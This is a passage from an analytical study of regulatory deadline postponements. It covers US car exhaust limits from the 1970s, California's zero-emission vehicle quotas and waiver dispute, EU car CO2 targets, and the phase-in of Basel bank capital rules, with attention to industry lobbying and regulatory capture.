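The full limit works out to a cut of more than 90 per cent because Congress measured the required cut from 1970 models, which already had some controls. The percentages also make the interim limits look closer to the full limit than they were. A car that met the national interim limit could still emit nearly four times the hydrocarbons and more than four times the carbon monoxide that the full limit allowed.

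EPA staff estimated how the one-year delay would affect air quality in the regions that needed traffic restrictions to meet health standards. They expected no measurable difference in smog in 21 of 26 regions, but the same was true of carbon monoxide in only 7 of 25, so they expected the delay to worsen carbon monoxide pollution in most of those regions. The interim limits reduced this harm. If the EPA had extended the 1974 limits instead, each new car could have emitted about twice as much.

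Chrysler almost failed the good-faith condition. The company had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it chose Universal Oil Products to develop its catalysts without having tested that supplier's version of the chosen type on a car, and all its own durability tests had used Engelhard's. Ruckelshaus found that price had dominated the choice, and the saving was about $5 a car.

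Even so, Ruckelshaus accepted Chrysler's good faith "with serious reservations", because the opposite finding could have closed the company in 1975 and put its workers out of work. The least prepared company thus got relief partly because it was so unprepared, as Kleit's model predicts. The only penalty for failing the good-faith condition was too severe for a regulator to use. A charge on each car sold might have worked better.

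Neither side liked the compromise. Time reported that the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called it "capitulation", while the chairman of General Motors was "dismayed" that the interim limits were so strict. Henry Ford II doubted that his company could meet them without putting expensive and untried catalysts on most of its cars.

### California as a production trial

Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Under the 1973 decision, every ordinary passenger car sold in the state from the 1975 model year would need a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that burns off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. California had asked for a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams, but Ruckelshaus refused to approve it because carmakers might have met it without converters. He imposed a federal limit of 9 grams instead.

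Ruckelshaus rejected a single national limit between the two because companies that were behind would have had to put catalysts on most of their cars, while the leaders needed few or none. The companies least able to handle a new technology would have introduced most of it. A trial in California alone required every company to fit catalysts across its range, but only on cars sold there. California was also used to enforcing its own car standards, and its big cities were far from other states.

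The industry could learn more from the trial about production than about how catalysts aged. The 1975 models would go on sale in late summer 1974, and the EPA would start certifying 1976 models that autumn. That left only a few months to learn how well catalysts lasted in customers' cars, although a company could change some parts after certification had begun.

Catalysts quickly spread beyond the California trial. Ruckelshaus had expected them on about 10 per cent of cars sold in other states. By March 1975 General Motors had put them on 85 per cent of its cars, according to a *Science* article by Constance Holden that Muskie (1975) reprinted in *Clean Air Act*, a statement in the Congressional Record. Two years earlier the company had said that fitting them to its 1975 models was out of the question. Engineers had been detuning engines to reduce pollution, which used more fuel. Catalysts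 let them tune engines for mileage again, and the fuel savings more than covered the price of the device.

This casts doubt on the 1973 warnings without refuting them. The companies could choose which models outside California got catalysts, and the interim limits demanded less of each catalyst than the full limits would have. A company that had to put catalysts on every car and meet the full limits in the first year would have had less room for mistakes. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that General Motors could move much faster than it had said.

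### Further postponements, 1974 to 1977

The court had called the 1976 deadline absolute, but in 1974 Congress delayed the full limits at the industry's request. Sources disagree on the new date. The EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994), a chronology, gives 1978 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. But Holden reported in March 1975 that the legal deadline was then 1977 and that carmakers had asked the EPA for one more year. White House papers from that June give 1978. The chronology appears to have merged Congress's delay to 1977 with the extra year that Russell Train, Ruckelshaus's successor, granted in March 1975.

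| Decision | Full hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits due | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 law | 1975 | 0.4 grams in 1976 |
| EPA, April 1973 | 1976 | No change |
| Congress, 1974 | 1977 | 0.4 grams in 1978 |
| EPA, March 1975 | 1978 | No change |
| President Ford's proposal, June 1975 (not adopted) | After 1981 | 3.1 grams until 1981 |
| Congress, 1977 | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide | 1.0 gram in 1981 |

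Train also advised Congress to keep the interim limits of 1.5 and 15 grams for 1977 to 1979 and to apply California's limits of 0.9 and 9.0 in 1980 and 1981. In January, President Gerald Ford had suggested applying California's limits sooner, from 1977, in return for a promise by carmakers to improve fuel economy by 40 per cent by 1980. In June he instead asked Congress to freeze the existing limits for five years, as the carmakers had been asking.

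The first of the White House's three reasons was that stricter limits would barely improve the air. The Energy Resources Council (1975), which coordinated the administration's energy policy, calculated that 20 of 30 regions with a smog problem would still miss the health standard in 1985 whichever option Congress chose. Car exhaust produced only a quarter of all hydrocarbon emissions, so a stricter limit on cars could not reduce smog much on its own. Carbon monoxide comes mostly from cars, but only Denver's compliance in 1985 depended on a limit stricter than the interim one.

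These calculations count regions that pass or fail, and a region can have much cleaner air and still fail. They also stop at 1985, when many older cars would still be on the road.

The second reason was fuel. The oil embargo of 1973 and 1974 had made petrol expensive, and the Council expected tighter limits to raise both the price of cars and the cost of running them. But *Auto Emissions Fact Sheet* (Muskie, 1977) reported that average fuel economy rose by 13.5 per cent in 1975, when the limits tightened most. Chrysler's rose by 12 per cent, although the company had predicted a loss.

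Muskie, the main author of the 1970 law, was defending it. The averages also reflect other changes to the cars, so they do not isolate the effect of the catalyst. But they make it hard to believe that strict limits had to waste fuel. According to Holden, the 1975 models had already achieved much of the 40 per cent improvement that carmakers had promised in return for a freeze.

### The sulphate scare

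The third reason was a health risk from the catalysts. Petrol contains sulphur, which leaves an engine as sulphur dioxide, and catalysts turn some of this into a mist of sulphuric acid at the height where people breathe. In January 1975 the EPA estimated that under the interim limits the acid could become a serious health problem with 1981 models, or with 1979 models in unfavourable weather. Applying California's limits nationwide would bring these dates forward to 1979 and 1977, because the catalysts would need extra air to remove more pollution and would make more acid.

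Nobody could yet measure precisely how much sulphuric acid cars emitted or how much collected in the air people breathed. An EPA researcher told Holden that the risks were beginning to look overblown. The agency planned a limit on the acid for 1979 models, but its chronology of car standards, published 15 years later, lists no such limit.

The sulphate scare came from government scientists and apparently not from carmakers. At the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975), where officials presented the freeze, a reporter told them that Ford and General Motors welcomed the decision but thought sulphates were the wrong reason for it. John Quarles, the EPA's deputy head, said the agency had judged a significant postponement necessary because of the sulphate concern. This weakens the case for capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since the industry's own action does not explain why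 the EPA changed its mind, though it does not show that the decision was right.

A reporter also said that the National Academy of Sciences had found three weeks earlier that carmakers could reach the final limits. Quarles replied that the administration disagreed, and the EPA disputed parts of the analysis. Holden had already written that the EPA's own research and the Academy's left "little doubt" that the limits were technically feasible. The Academy's doubts had been one of the conditions for relief in 1973, but by 1975 its view favoured the original law, and the president proposed to override it.

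Congress never adopted the five-year freeze. In 1976 a filibuster killed a bill that set new deadlines. The next year two senators, Robert Griffin and Donald Riegle, proposed final limits of 9.0 grams for carbon monoxide and 2.0 for nitrogen oxides. In reply, Muskie cited EPA tests in which several 1977 California models from all four big American companies had already met the limits the Senate committee proposed for 1979. All the American companies had also said they could meet the committee's final limits in 1980. By then the feasibility of the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits was no longer seriously in doubt, yet the final law gave carmakers until 1981 to meet the carbon monoxide limit.

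### What the extra years produced

In 1976 the standards still seemed to be eroding. The interim limits prevented that outcome because they were binding and strict enough to change what carmakers built. A company that had installed catalysts to meet the interim limits had much less to gain from defeating the full limits.

The delay also allowed time for a better catalyst. The first catalysts cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but not nitrogen oxides. A three-way catalyst cuts all three, but only when the engine burns air and fuel in almost exactly the right proportion. The Energy Resources Council put the permitted error at about half a per cent, while normal production varied by 7 to 10 per cent. The engine therefore needs an oxygen sensor in the exhaust to correct the mixture continuously.

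In 1975 the three-way catalyst was at an early stage. Volvo sold it in California in 1977, which added $25 to $50 to the buyer's cost. Volvo's version improved fuel economy by 10 per cent, and the device also avoided most of the extra sulphuric acid. Two American companies planned to put it on some of their 1978 Californian cars as a production trial. By 1981, according to the EPA, most new cars had three-way catalysts with on-board computers.

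It is debatable how much of this needed six years. The 1973 extension has the strongest support, because suppliers as well as carmakers gave evidence for it, a court had reviewed the reasoning, and the companies had to use the year. The later extensions rested on weaker evidence and gave companies little to prove. But if carmakers had been forced to meet all three original limits in 1976, they might have had to commit to a dual catalyst, an earlier design that used more fuel, and might have had less money left for the three-way type. A study by Columbia, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recommended delay in 1974 on the similar grounds that strict dates would lock companies into the first workable technology. Holden answered that only mandatory standards had got carmakers to work on new technology.

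The delay also led to more pollution, because each year of looser limits added another set of dirtier cars that would stay on the road for a decade. Muskie reported that by 1977 total hydrocarbon emissions from cars had fallen by only 14 per cent since 1970 and carbon monoxide by 16 per cent, while nitrogen oxides had risen by 16 per cent. Much of this had nothing to do with the postponements. Only about a tenth of cars are replaced in a year, and cars in use emitted on average twice the carbon monoxide that their limits allowed, often because their carburettors were badly adjusted.

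### The weaker nitrogen oxide limit

For nitrogen oxides, the rule itself changed, and carmakers can claim some scientific support for the change. In 1973, Ruckelshaus refused to permanently loosen the other limits but said that new medical evidence showed the nitrogen oxide limit was unreasonably strict. In 1977, the Senate committee concluded that a limit of 1.0 gram would protect public health and still force carmakers to develop better technology. Its bill kept 0.4 gram as a research target, and every year companies would have to submit prototypes that met it.

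The best argument against the new limit comes from the fact sheet written to defend it, where Muskie wrote that total emissions of nitrogen oxides would rise over the next 20 years at any car limit above 0.4 grams, even with strict controls on power stations and factories. The relaxation therefore counts as erosion, but evidence of capture is thin. Muskie, the law's main author, supported 1.0 against a rival bill that would have allowed 2.0, and the limit was strict enough that carmakers adopted the three-way catalyst. Congress required further cuts in 1990, and the EPA began phasing in a limit of 0.4 grams with 1994 models, 18 years later than the original law required.

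## Electric car quotas in California and carbon limits in the European Union

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, required zero-emission vehicles to make up at least 2 per cent of each large carmaker's sales in the state from 1998, 5 per cent from 2001 and 10 per cent from 2003. These vehicles could release no smog-forming pollutants, and at the time only a battery electric car could realistically qualify. Carmakers would therefore have to build a different kind of car, whereas they could meet the exhaust limits of the 1970s by adding equipment to a petrol car.

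*The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) describes the quotas as a small provision in a large programme of limits on cars and fuels. The quotas applied at first to seven companies: Chrysler, Ford, General Motors, Honda, Mazda, Nissan and Toyota. A company could save credits for later years, buy them from a rival, or pay $5,000 for each car it failed to deliver. The Board would review the rule every two years.

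Regulators then rewrote the quotas four times. By the fourth revision, the start date had moved from 1998 to 2005, and cars with combustion engines could earn most of the credits.

| Decision | Quotas begin | What a large carmaker had to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1998 | 2%, then 5%, then 10% from 2003, all zero-emission |
| 1996 | 2003 | 10%, all zero-emission |
| 1998–99 | 2003 | 10%, at least 4% zero-emission and the rest from very clean petrol cars |
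| 2001 | 2003 | 10%, rising to 16% by 2018, with at least 2% zero-emission at first |
| 2003 | 2005 | The 2001 mix, or a share of about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008 plus hybrids and very clean petrol cars |

### The bargain of 1996

In 1995 the Board hired four battery specialists to find out whether the technology would be ready. They visited nine manufacturers and questioned eleven other developers in writing. They concluded that in 1998 carmakers would have only improved versions of older batteries, mainly lead-acid ones with a short range. They thought nickel-metal hydride and lithium-ion batteries could reach commercial production in 2000 or 2001 if there were no delays. In March 1996 the Board removed the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10 per cent quota for 2003.

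The California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* argued that disappointing early cars could put buyers off electric cars altogether. It said that if the Board enforced the quotas and the market failed, the programme would be set back by far more than five years.

The evidence for repealing the early quotas was weaker on buyers than on batteries. Collantes (2005) notes in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, a study of the rule's first 14 years, that the specialists had not studied the market, so the forecast of weak demand relied on the carmakers' own opinion. The companies had also told the Board in confidence that they could build more than 14,000 electric cars a year from 1998. The Board put the 5 per cent quota for 2001 at about 50,000 cars, which implies roughly 20,000 for the first quota of 2 per cent. By these figures, the companies could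 build about 70 per cent of the first quota. When a member of the public asked why the Board had repealed the early quotas instead of softening them, officials replied that a lasting market needed better batteries.

In return for the delay, the seven companies signed agreements with the Board. They promised to:

- keep enough capacity to meet whatever demand for electric cars appeared;
- build about 3,750 electric cars with advanced batteries between 1998 and 2000, although the Board's later history of the programme gives the figure as more than 1,800;
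- sell cleaner petrol cars in the rest of the country, which would make up for the lost pollution cuts by 2010;
- show the Board their product plans every two years and accept site visits.

The agreements were a much weaker substitute than the interim exhaust limits of 1973, which applied to every new car. The companies had promised at most about 6 per cent of the roughly 60,000 electric cars that the original quotas would have required between 1998 and 2000. The Board had also removed the intermediate quotas between zero and 10 per cent. By its own estimates, carmakers would have to go from a few thousand demonstration cars to around 100,000 in 2003. In Kleit's model, a schedule like this ends in further relief.

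Battery developers had told the specialists that the mandate was key to attracting their investors. Officials accepted that the delay might ruin some small electric car businesses and make others doubt the Board's commitment, but said the Board could not use regulation "to shore up marginal businesses". They expected the 2003 quota to preserve most of the incentive.

Some objectors accused the three big American carmakers and the oil industry of secretly coordinating a campaign to discredit electric cars. According to Collantes, the oil industry did pay for lobbying groups. The Board answered that it had acted because of the state of the batteries. The specialists' findings support that for 1998, but they do not explain why the Board also dropped the quotas for 2001 and 2002, when the better batteries might already have been in production.

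### Partial credits and a lawsuit

In 1998 and 1999 the Board began to accept partial credits. A petrol car could earn a credit of 0.2 if it met the strictest exhaust limits, let no fuel evaporate and carried a 15-year emissions warranty. Large carmakers could use these credits for up to 6 of the 10 percentage points. A company needed five such cars to replace one electric car, so the concession would put many very clean petrol cars on the road.

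The carmakers delivered the demonstration cars they had promised, but a wider market did not develop. The Board's executive officer told a hearing in 2001 both that there was no market and that companies were not offering the vehicles. Outsiders could not easily tell whether demand or supply was lacking, and the agreements included no test to distinguish the two.

A second panel report in 2000 found that nickel-metal hydride batteries gave a range of 75 to 100 miles and performed acceptably. But a battery pack would cost between $9,500 and $13,000 at the volumes the 2003 quota required. The Board's staff estimated that a full-size electric car would cost $13,000 to $24,000 more than a petrol one in the near term. The penalty for failing to deliver one was still $5,000, so a company that looked only at the direct cost would have paid it.

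The Board nevertheless voted in September 2000 to keep the basic quotas, which surprised even its own staff. Four months later it agreed to changes that reduced the number of cars needed. An electric car from the 2001 or 2002 model year would count four times, with further credit for long range. Hybrids, which combine a petrol engine with a battery and motor, could fill half of the 4 per cent that the Board had reserved for zero-emission cars. In exchange, the total quota would rise in steps to 16 per cent by 2018. From 2007 the Board would also include larger vehicles such as minivans in the sales used to calculate the quota, eventually increasing that total by about 70 per cent. The revisions made the rule easier to meet at first and left the stricter requirements to later managers.

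General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued in January 2002, challenging the Board's use of fuel economy to calculate some hybrid credits, because only the federal government may regulate fuel economy. In June a federal judge blocked all the 2001 amendments for the 2003 and 2004 model years. The Board had added the credits to make compliance easier, but like its other concessions they made the rule more complicated, and they gave opponents a legal argument that they would not have had against a plain quota.

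The Board rewrote the credits without reference to fuel economy and moved the start to 2005. It also gave large carmakers the option of splitting among themselves the production of about 250 hydrogen fuel-cell cars by 2008 and earning the rest of their credits with hybrids and clean petrol cars. Carmakers had already stopped producing battery electric cars.

In 2003, staff also proposed leaving the fuel-cell numbers for 2009 to 2011 open until an independent panel reported on the technology. According to the California Air Resources Board's *The 2003 Amendments to the California Zero Emission Vehicle Program Regulations* (2004), many people warned that carmakers would then hold back their research and tell the panel that nobody had made progress. Consultants critical of the mandate objected that companies might instead prepare for the worst and spend too much. Drawing on its own history,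 the Board set a firm number for 2009.

### Milestone or invitation to lobby

The reviews, held every two years, gave the Board good information. Independent specialists reported in public, anyone could testify, and board members had to disclose private contacts with interested parties. A review could also end with the quotas intact, as one did when the Board voted in September 2000.

However, the reviews were not milestones for carmakers, because they set a date for the regulator but no task for the companies. The 1996 agreements came close to being milestones, since they listed numbers of cars and required product plans. But keeping those promises did not help a company get relief in 2003, and companies that did the minimum got the same relief as everyone else. There was no equivalent of the "good faith" test that Chrysler nearly failed in 1973.

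The reviews also affected how companies behaved from the start. Collantes, who interviewed about 50 people involved, found that carmakers paid little attention to the electric quotas in 1990 because limits on petrol cars were due sooner and they felt they could safely fight the quotas later. The oil industry's attacks grew towards the 1996 review and largely stopped once the industry decided that electric cars were no threat.

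Collantes also tried to measure whether the regulator drifted towards the industry. Collantes scored testimony at four hearings on questions such as whether the technology was ready, then grouped speakers with similar views. The Board's staff were grouped with the public health campaigners in 1990 and 1996. By 2003 they were in the group that doubted the technology was viable, along with most of the carmakers. This shift is consistent with capture, but also with learning, since battery costs had disappointed everybody. The method covers only public statements, and the grouping changes with the number of topics counted.

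It is also unclear whether the companies coordinated. People from the industry and the Board told Collantes that competition made it very hard for the companies to act together, and that the Board exploited this by looking for the strictest rule that any one company would accept. Participants in a secret agreement would have had reason to say the same. Still, two companies sued while others negotiated, which makes full collusion unlikely.

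### Verdicts on the programme

*Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program* (Bedsworth and Taylor, 2007), the best-known criticism, found that the programme had helped bring thousands of extremely clean cars to California, though by very different means from those its creators intended. Its publisher, the Public Policy Institute of California (2007), called the programme "disappointing" and said it had done little to make battery electric cars cheaper or better. The institute argued that regulators had tied the goals to one technology and overestimated how fast it would mature. When the technology fell short, regulators made major changes to the programme, which sent businesses uncertain signals and may have slowed innovation.

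The last point counts against the revisions more than against the mandate. If uncertainty about the quotas discouraged investment, the postponements caused part of the poor result, and nobody can say what firm quotas would have produced. They might have forced companies to build better cars, or led them to pay the penalties and persuade the legislature to abolish the rule.

Defenders credit the programme with keeping both a technology and a regulator going until batteries became cheap. Collantes and Sperling report that some observers credit it with launching a revolution in clean cars, though they do not judge the claim themselves. Sperling joined the Board in 2007, the year before the article appeared. Some evidence supports the claim. One electric drive company testified at the 1990 hearing, and 13 organisations from the industry testified in 2003. Massachusetts, New York and Vermont copied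 the mandate. The credit market survived every revision, and Tesla, founded in 2003, later earned money by selling credits to established carmakers.

The evidence that California made batteries cheap is much weaker. In 2000 the Board's specialists expected lithium-ion batteries to cost about $600 per kilowatt-hour and to last only two to four years. By the mid-2020s packs cost less than a quarter as much per kilowatt-hour. Much of the improvement came from the makers of portable electronics and later from mass production of electric cars in China. In 2003 one of the specialists told the Board that work on batteries for electric cars had declined over three years while work on hybrid batteries was growing, and that the hybrid work would bring down the cost of both. Toyota began selling a hybrid in Japan in 1997, before California gave hybrids any credit, although the original mandate may have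 encouraged some of the research.

The programme therefore probably did more for clean petrol cars and young electric car companies than for the battery, a question that patent studies have also tried to settle. Judged by what happened to the quotas, the 1996 delay eroded the regulation, because the Board kept the date and headline number for 2003 but later gave up both.

### The 2035 rule and the fight over California's waiver

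Cheaper batteries let the Board return to a stricter version of its original idea. In 2022 it adopted quotas that began at 35 per cent of 2026 models and reached 100 per cent in 2035, with plug-in hybrids counting for a limited share. But California can set its own car standards only if the EPA grants it a waiver from federal law, so opponents could also seek relief from the federal government.

*US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the EPA sent the waiver to Congress in 2025, and that Congress cancelled it after Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate overturn an agency's rule by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. California has sued over the cancellation, and the case is pending.

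In June 2026 the EPA tried to do the same with four more waivers covering cars, trucks and garden equipment, one of them from 2009. California sued again, and on 2 September Judge Beryl Howell blocked the attempt and told the agency to restore the earlier position as far as it could. The Congressional Review Act generally covers rules but not orders, and the EPA had reclassified the waivers as rules (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*). The injunction is preliminary and does not revive the 2035 quotas.

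This was a cancellation rather than a delay, and industry's part in it is on the public record. Carpenter and Moss would still ask whether lobbying explains the result, because the administration had its own reasons for its broad campaign against electric car requirements. If the courts uphold the method, a later president could not easily give California its powers back. Carmakers deciding whether to prepare for California's quotas now have to guess how judges will rule as well as what the Board will do.

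### Averaging the European limits

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars that each company sells. From 2025 the law required the average across the EU to be 15 per cent below its 2021 level. In 2023 the EU adopted a 100 per cent cut for 2035, which would in effect end sales of new petrol and diesel cars. When sales of electric cars grew more slowly than carmakers had planned, many companies faced fines for 2025.

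In 2025 the EU let each company meet its limit on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027 instead of every year. Suppose a company's limit is 100 grams per kilometre and its cars emit 108 in the first year and 102 in the second. If it sells the same number of cars each year, its cars must average 90 in the third. The company gets more time but still has to make up the excess. In 1996 California did not require any carmaker to make up missed electric car sales.

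The arrangement has two weaknesses. A company that is far behind by 2027 will have to cut its emissions implausibly steeply that year, and will have a strong reason to ask for more time. The arrangement also reduced the reward for companies that were ready in 2025. EU law lets carmakers pool their emissions, so a company well under its limit could charge a rival to pool with it, but rivals with three years to comply had less need to pay. The result will not be clear until the 2027 figures are in.

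### Reopening the 2035 target

In December 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, went beyond averaging and suggested replacing the 100 per cent cut with 90 per cent and requiring carmakers to offset the remaining 10 per cent. Padeanu reports in *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035* that three large party groups in the European Parliament agreed in October 2026 on a weaker figure of 87.5 per cent.

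The Parliament's environment committee adopted that figure on 4 November by 48 votes to 30 (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). Its draft would let carmakers use credits for low-carbon European steel to cover up to another 7.5 points. It would also lower the targets for vans from 100 per cent to 80 in 2035 and from 50 per cent to 35 in 2030. *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035* (Leroy, 2026) describes the committee's text as more favourable to carmakers than a compromise France and Germany reached on 15 October.

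With a cut of 87.5 per cent, about one new car in eight could still be a petrol car that emitted as much as the average car of 2021, or a larger share could be hybrids. The steel credits would cut emissions from steelmaking, but not from the cars.

Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026), published on 7 December, reports that new plans would drop the duty to offset the last 10 per cent altogether. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, so the 100 per cent target remains the law for now, though no version under discussion would keep it.

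Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) attributes the committee's vote to heavy pressure from the car industry and governments. That fits one part of the test for capture, since the industry applied pressure and policy moved in its favor. Governments also had their own reasons, above all jobs. Manfred Weber, who leads the largest party group in the Parliament, welcomed the October deal as good news for hundreds of thousands of car workers.

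Companies that had prepared for the original target lose some of their advantage. Victorzon (2026) reports in *EU-partier enas* that Volvo Cars warned the relief could damage Europe's competitiveness in electric cars. Volvo has a commercial interest in strict limits, much as Unocal had in its petrol standard.

The EU is also acting earlier than the American regulators did, nine years before the 2035 deadline. This reduces the unfairness to prepared companies that Judge Leventhal saw in late relief, but nobody can show so far ahead that the industry will be unable to comply. In 1973 Ruckelshaus had durability tests and testimony from catalyst suppliers when he considered a deadline two years away. The EU could have kept the target and scheduled a review nearer 2035, with each company presenting evidence of its own efforts.

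## Bank capital rules since 2010

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets international standards for bank capital. These have no legal force until each member writes them into its own law, so the Committee cannot set binding dates as California and the EU could for carmakers. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, it agreed on two large packages, in 2010 and 2017, and gave banks years to comply with both. Most large banks met the 2010 capital ratios long before the final deadline in 2019. The 2017 package was due to start in 2022, but as of December 2026 the EU applies only part of it, the UK has not started, and the United States has not adopted it.

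### What a capital ratio measures

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, mainly shareholders' money and profits it has kept. For example, a bank might have 20 in government bonds, 40 in mortgages and 40 in business loans, and owe 94 to depositors and other lenders. Its capital is then 6. If it loses 4 on its loans, the shareholders bear the loss, but if it loses 7, it cannot repay everyone.

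Regulators compare capital with assets weighted by risk. If the bonds have a weight of zero, the mortgages 50 per cent and the business loans 100 per cent, the bank has risk-weighted assets of 0 + 20 + 40 = 60 and a capital ratio of 6/60, or 10 per cent. Its leverage ratio, which ignores risk, is 6 per cent. Most figures below refer to common equity tier 1 (CET1), the strictest category of capital, which consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits.

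Supervisors let many large banks estimate risk weights with their own models. If this bank's model halves the weight on business loans, its risk-weighted assets fall to 40 and its ratio rises to 15 per cent, although its capital hasn't changed. The 2010 rules mainly raised the required ratio and narrowed what counts as capital, and the 2017 rules mainly limited how banks could set risk weights.

### The schedule of 2010

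The older international rules required common equity of only 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets. In September 2010 the governors and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee raised this to 4.5 per cent and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank whose ratio falls into the buffer can keep operating but must limit its dividends and bonuses. The new rules, known as Basel III, were to be phased in, with a date for each step.

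| From 1 January | Minimum CET1 ratio | Buffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | none | 3.5% |
| 2014 | 4.0% | none | 4.0% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | none | 4.5% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% |

The Committee wanted banks to reach the new ratios by keeping profits and selling shares, without cutting their lending during a weak recovery. If the final rules had applied at the end of 2009, the big international banks in the Committee's sample would have averaged a ratio of 5.7 per cent, and those below 7 per cent would have needed another €577 billion in capital. The whole sample earned €209 billion that year.

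The Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 governments, set up the Macroeconomic Assessment Group to estimate the cost of the transition. The group assumed that banks would charge more for loans and lend less, and put those changes into central banks' forecasting models. In December 2010 it estimated that raising the average capital ratio by 1.3 percentage points over eight years would lower output by at most 0.22 per cent. Annual growth would be about 0.03 percentage points lower until the loss peaked, and the economy would then recover.

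An interim report in August had estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would lower output by about 0.19 per cent if banks had four years. At that rate, 1.3 points would have lowered output by about 0.25 per cent, so by the group's own estimates doubling the transition reduced the loss very little. The longer schedule probably did more to win agreement from governments whose banks were weak.

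The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, had forecast a loss of about 3 per cent of output over five years. The two forecasts are not strictly comparable, because the institute had assessed an earlier and tougher draft along with other reforms. But the difference fits a pattern that Berg, Boivin and Geeroms (2025) describe in *The quickly fading memory of why and when bank capital is important*. Official studies of capital rules find small economic costs, while the banking industry's studies find large ones. Academic studies put the cost of one more percentage point of capital at around 0.2 per cent of output, close to the official group's figure.

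### Why banks arrived early

In the Basel Committee's monitoring reports, the average common equity ratio of large international banks rose from 7.1 per cent in mid-2011, before any of the new minimums applied, to 10.2 per cent at the end of 2013, when the law in most places required 3.5 per cent. By then, the banks still below the final standard needed only about €15 billion in total, even with the surcharge the Committee had added for the most important banks. These figures use the full definition of capital, including deductions that did not become compulsory until 2018.

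Banks complied early on a scale that none of the car rules produced, partly because of how the schedule was designed. The Committee had published the final definition, so analysts could calculate a bank's "fully loaded" ratio, the ratio it would have if the whole package already applied. Investors had lost heavily on thinly capitalised banks and paid more attention to that number than to the legal minimum. A bank that waited until 2018 might also have had to sell shares to buyers who knew it had no choice. In Kleit's model, firms invest early when late compliance is expensive and relief is unlikely, and both seemed true of banks after 2010.

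Supervisors also pushed banks to raise capital faster. From 2011 the US Federal Reserve reviewed large banks' capital plans every year and could block dividends if a plan looked weak under a simulated recession. European authorities told big banks to reach a capital ratio of 9 per cent, on a looser definition of capital, by June 2012. In 2013 the British supervisor asked its largest banks to meet the 7 per cent standard by the end of that year. The international schedule became a minimum pace that national authorities could exceed.

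Front-loading had drawbacks. Economists who compared the banks covered by the European exercise with similar banks outside it found that the covered banks had raised their ratios largely by lending less, during a euro crisis in which companies in southern Europe had few other sources of credit. In the United States, where banks started earlier, Kress (2026) points out in *Courting Crisis* that they raised capital while expanding lending between 2009 and 2016. The economic recovery explains part of that, but the growth in lending is hard to reconcile with the 2010 forecasts that the banks had paid for.

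Capital also differs from a catalytic converter or a dust filter because a bank can undo the investment by paying the money out to shareholders when the requirement falls. Early compliance is therefore less risky, since a bank that prepares for a rule that never comes can recover most of what it put in. But early compliance also does less to protect the rule, because a bank with plenty of capital still gains from a lower requirement, whereas General Motors had much less reason to fight the final exhaust limits once it had catalysts on its cars.

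### The liquidity ratio

The Committee softened one part of the 2010 package before it took effect. The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Banks were to meet it in full on 1 January 2015, but in January 2013 the governors lowered the 2015 requirement to 60 per cent, rising by 10 points a year to 100 per cent in 2019.

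The governors also changed the content of the standard. Banks could count limited amounts of some shares, lower-rated corporate bonds and mortgage securities, and could assume smaller withdrawals of several kinds of deposit. The governors said they did not want the standard to hold back the recovery. The average ratio of large banks rose from 91 per cent at the end of 2011 to 119 per cent a year later, partly because the definition had become easier. The average was therefore above the full requirement two years before the first step took effect.

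This was erosion by the definition used here, since a weaker rule followed the postponement, but it was mild. The governors made one change, set a date for every step, and did not reopen the schedule. The full ratio applied in 2019.

### The package of 2017

The Committee then turned to banks' internal models. Banks were assigning very different weights to similar assets, which the Committee called worrying. In December 2014 it proposed an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement below the standard formula's result. The floor would be between 60 and 90 per cent of that result. In the example above, the standard formula gives risk-weighted assets of 60 and the bank's model gives 40. A floor of 72.5 per cent would make the bank use at least 43.5, so its ratio would be 13.8 per cent instead of 15.

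The floor divided the members. American regulators suspected that undercapitalised European banks were using models that made them look stronger than they were. German, Dutch and Nordic banks held many low-risk loans and stood to lose most from a floor. In January 2017 the Committee postponed its decision. GlobalCapital's *The beginning of the end for Basel?* argued that the Committee had to choose between a floor the Americans wanted and one so soft, or phased in so slowly, that "it might as well never happen". That December the members agreed on a floor of 72.5 per cent, to be phased in from 50 per cent in 2022 to the full level in 2027.

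The package also included new rules for the trading book, the securities and derivatives that a bank holds to trade. The crisis had shown that banks had far too little capital against trading losses. The Committee adopted the trading-book rules in January 2016 with a start in 2019, but it then found technical faults in their calibration, moved the start to 2022, and published a corrected version in January 2019. That delay was arguably productive, because the Committee identified the faults and fixed them in the added time.

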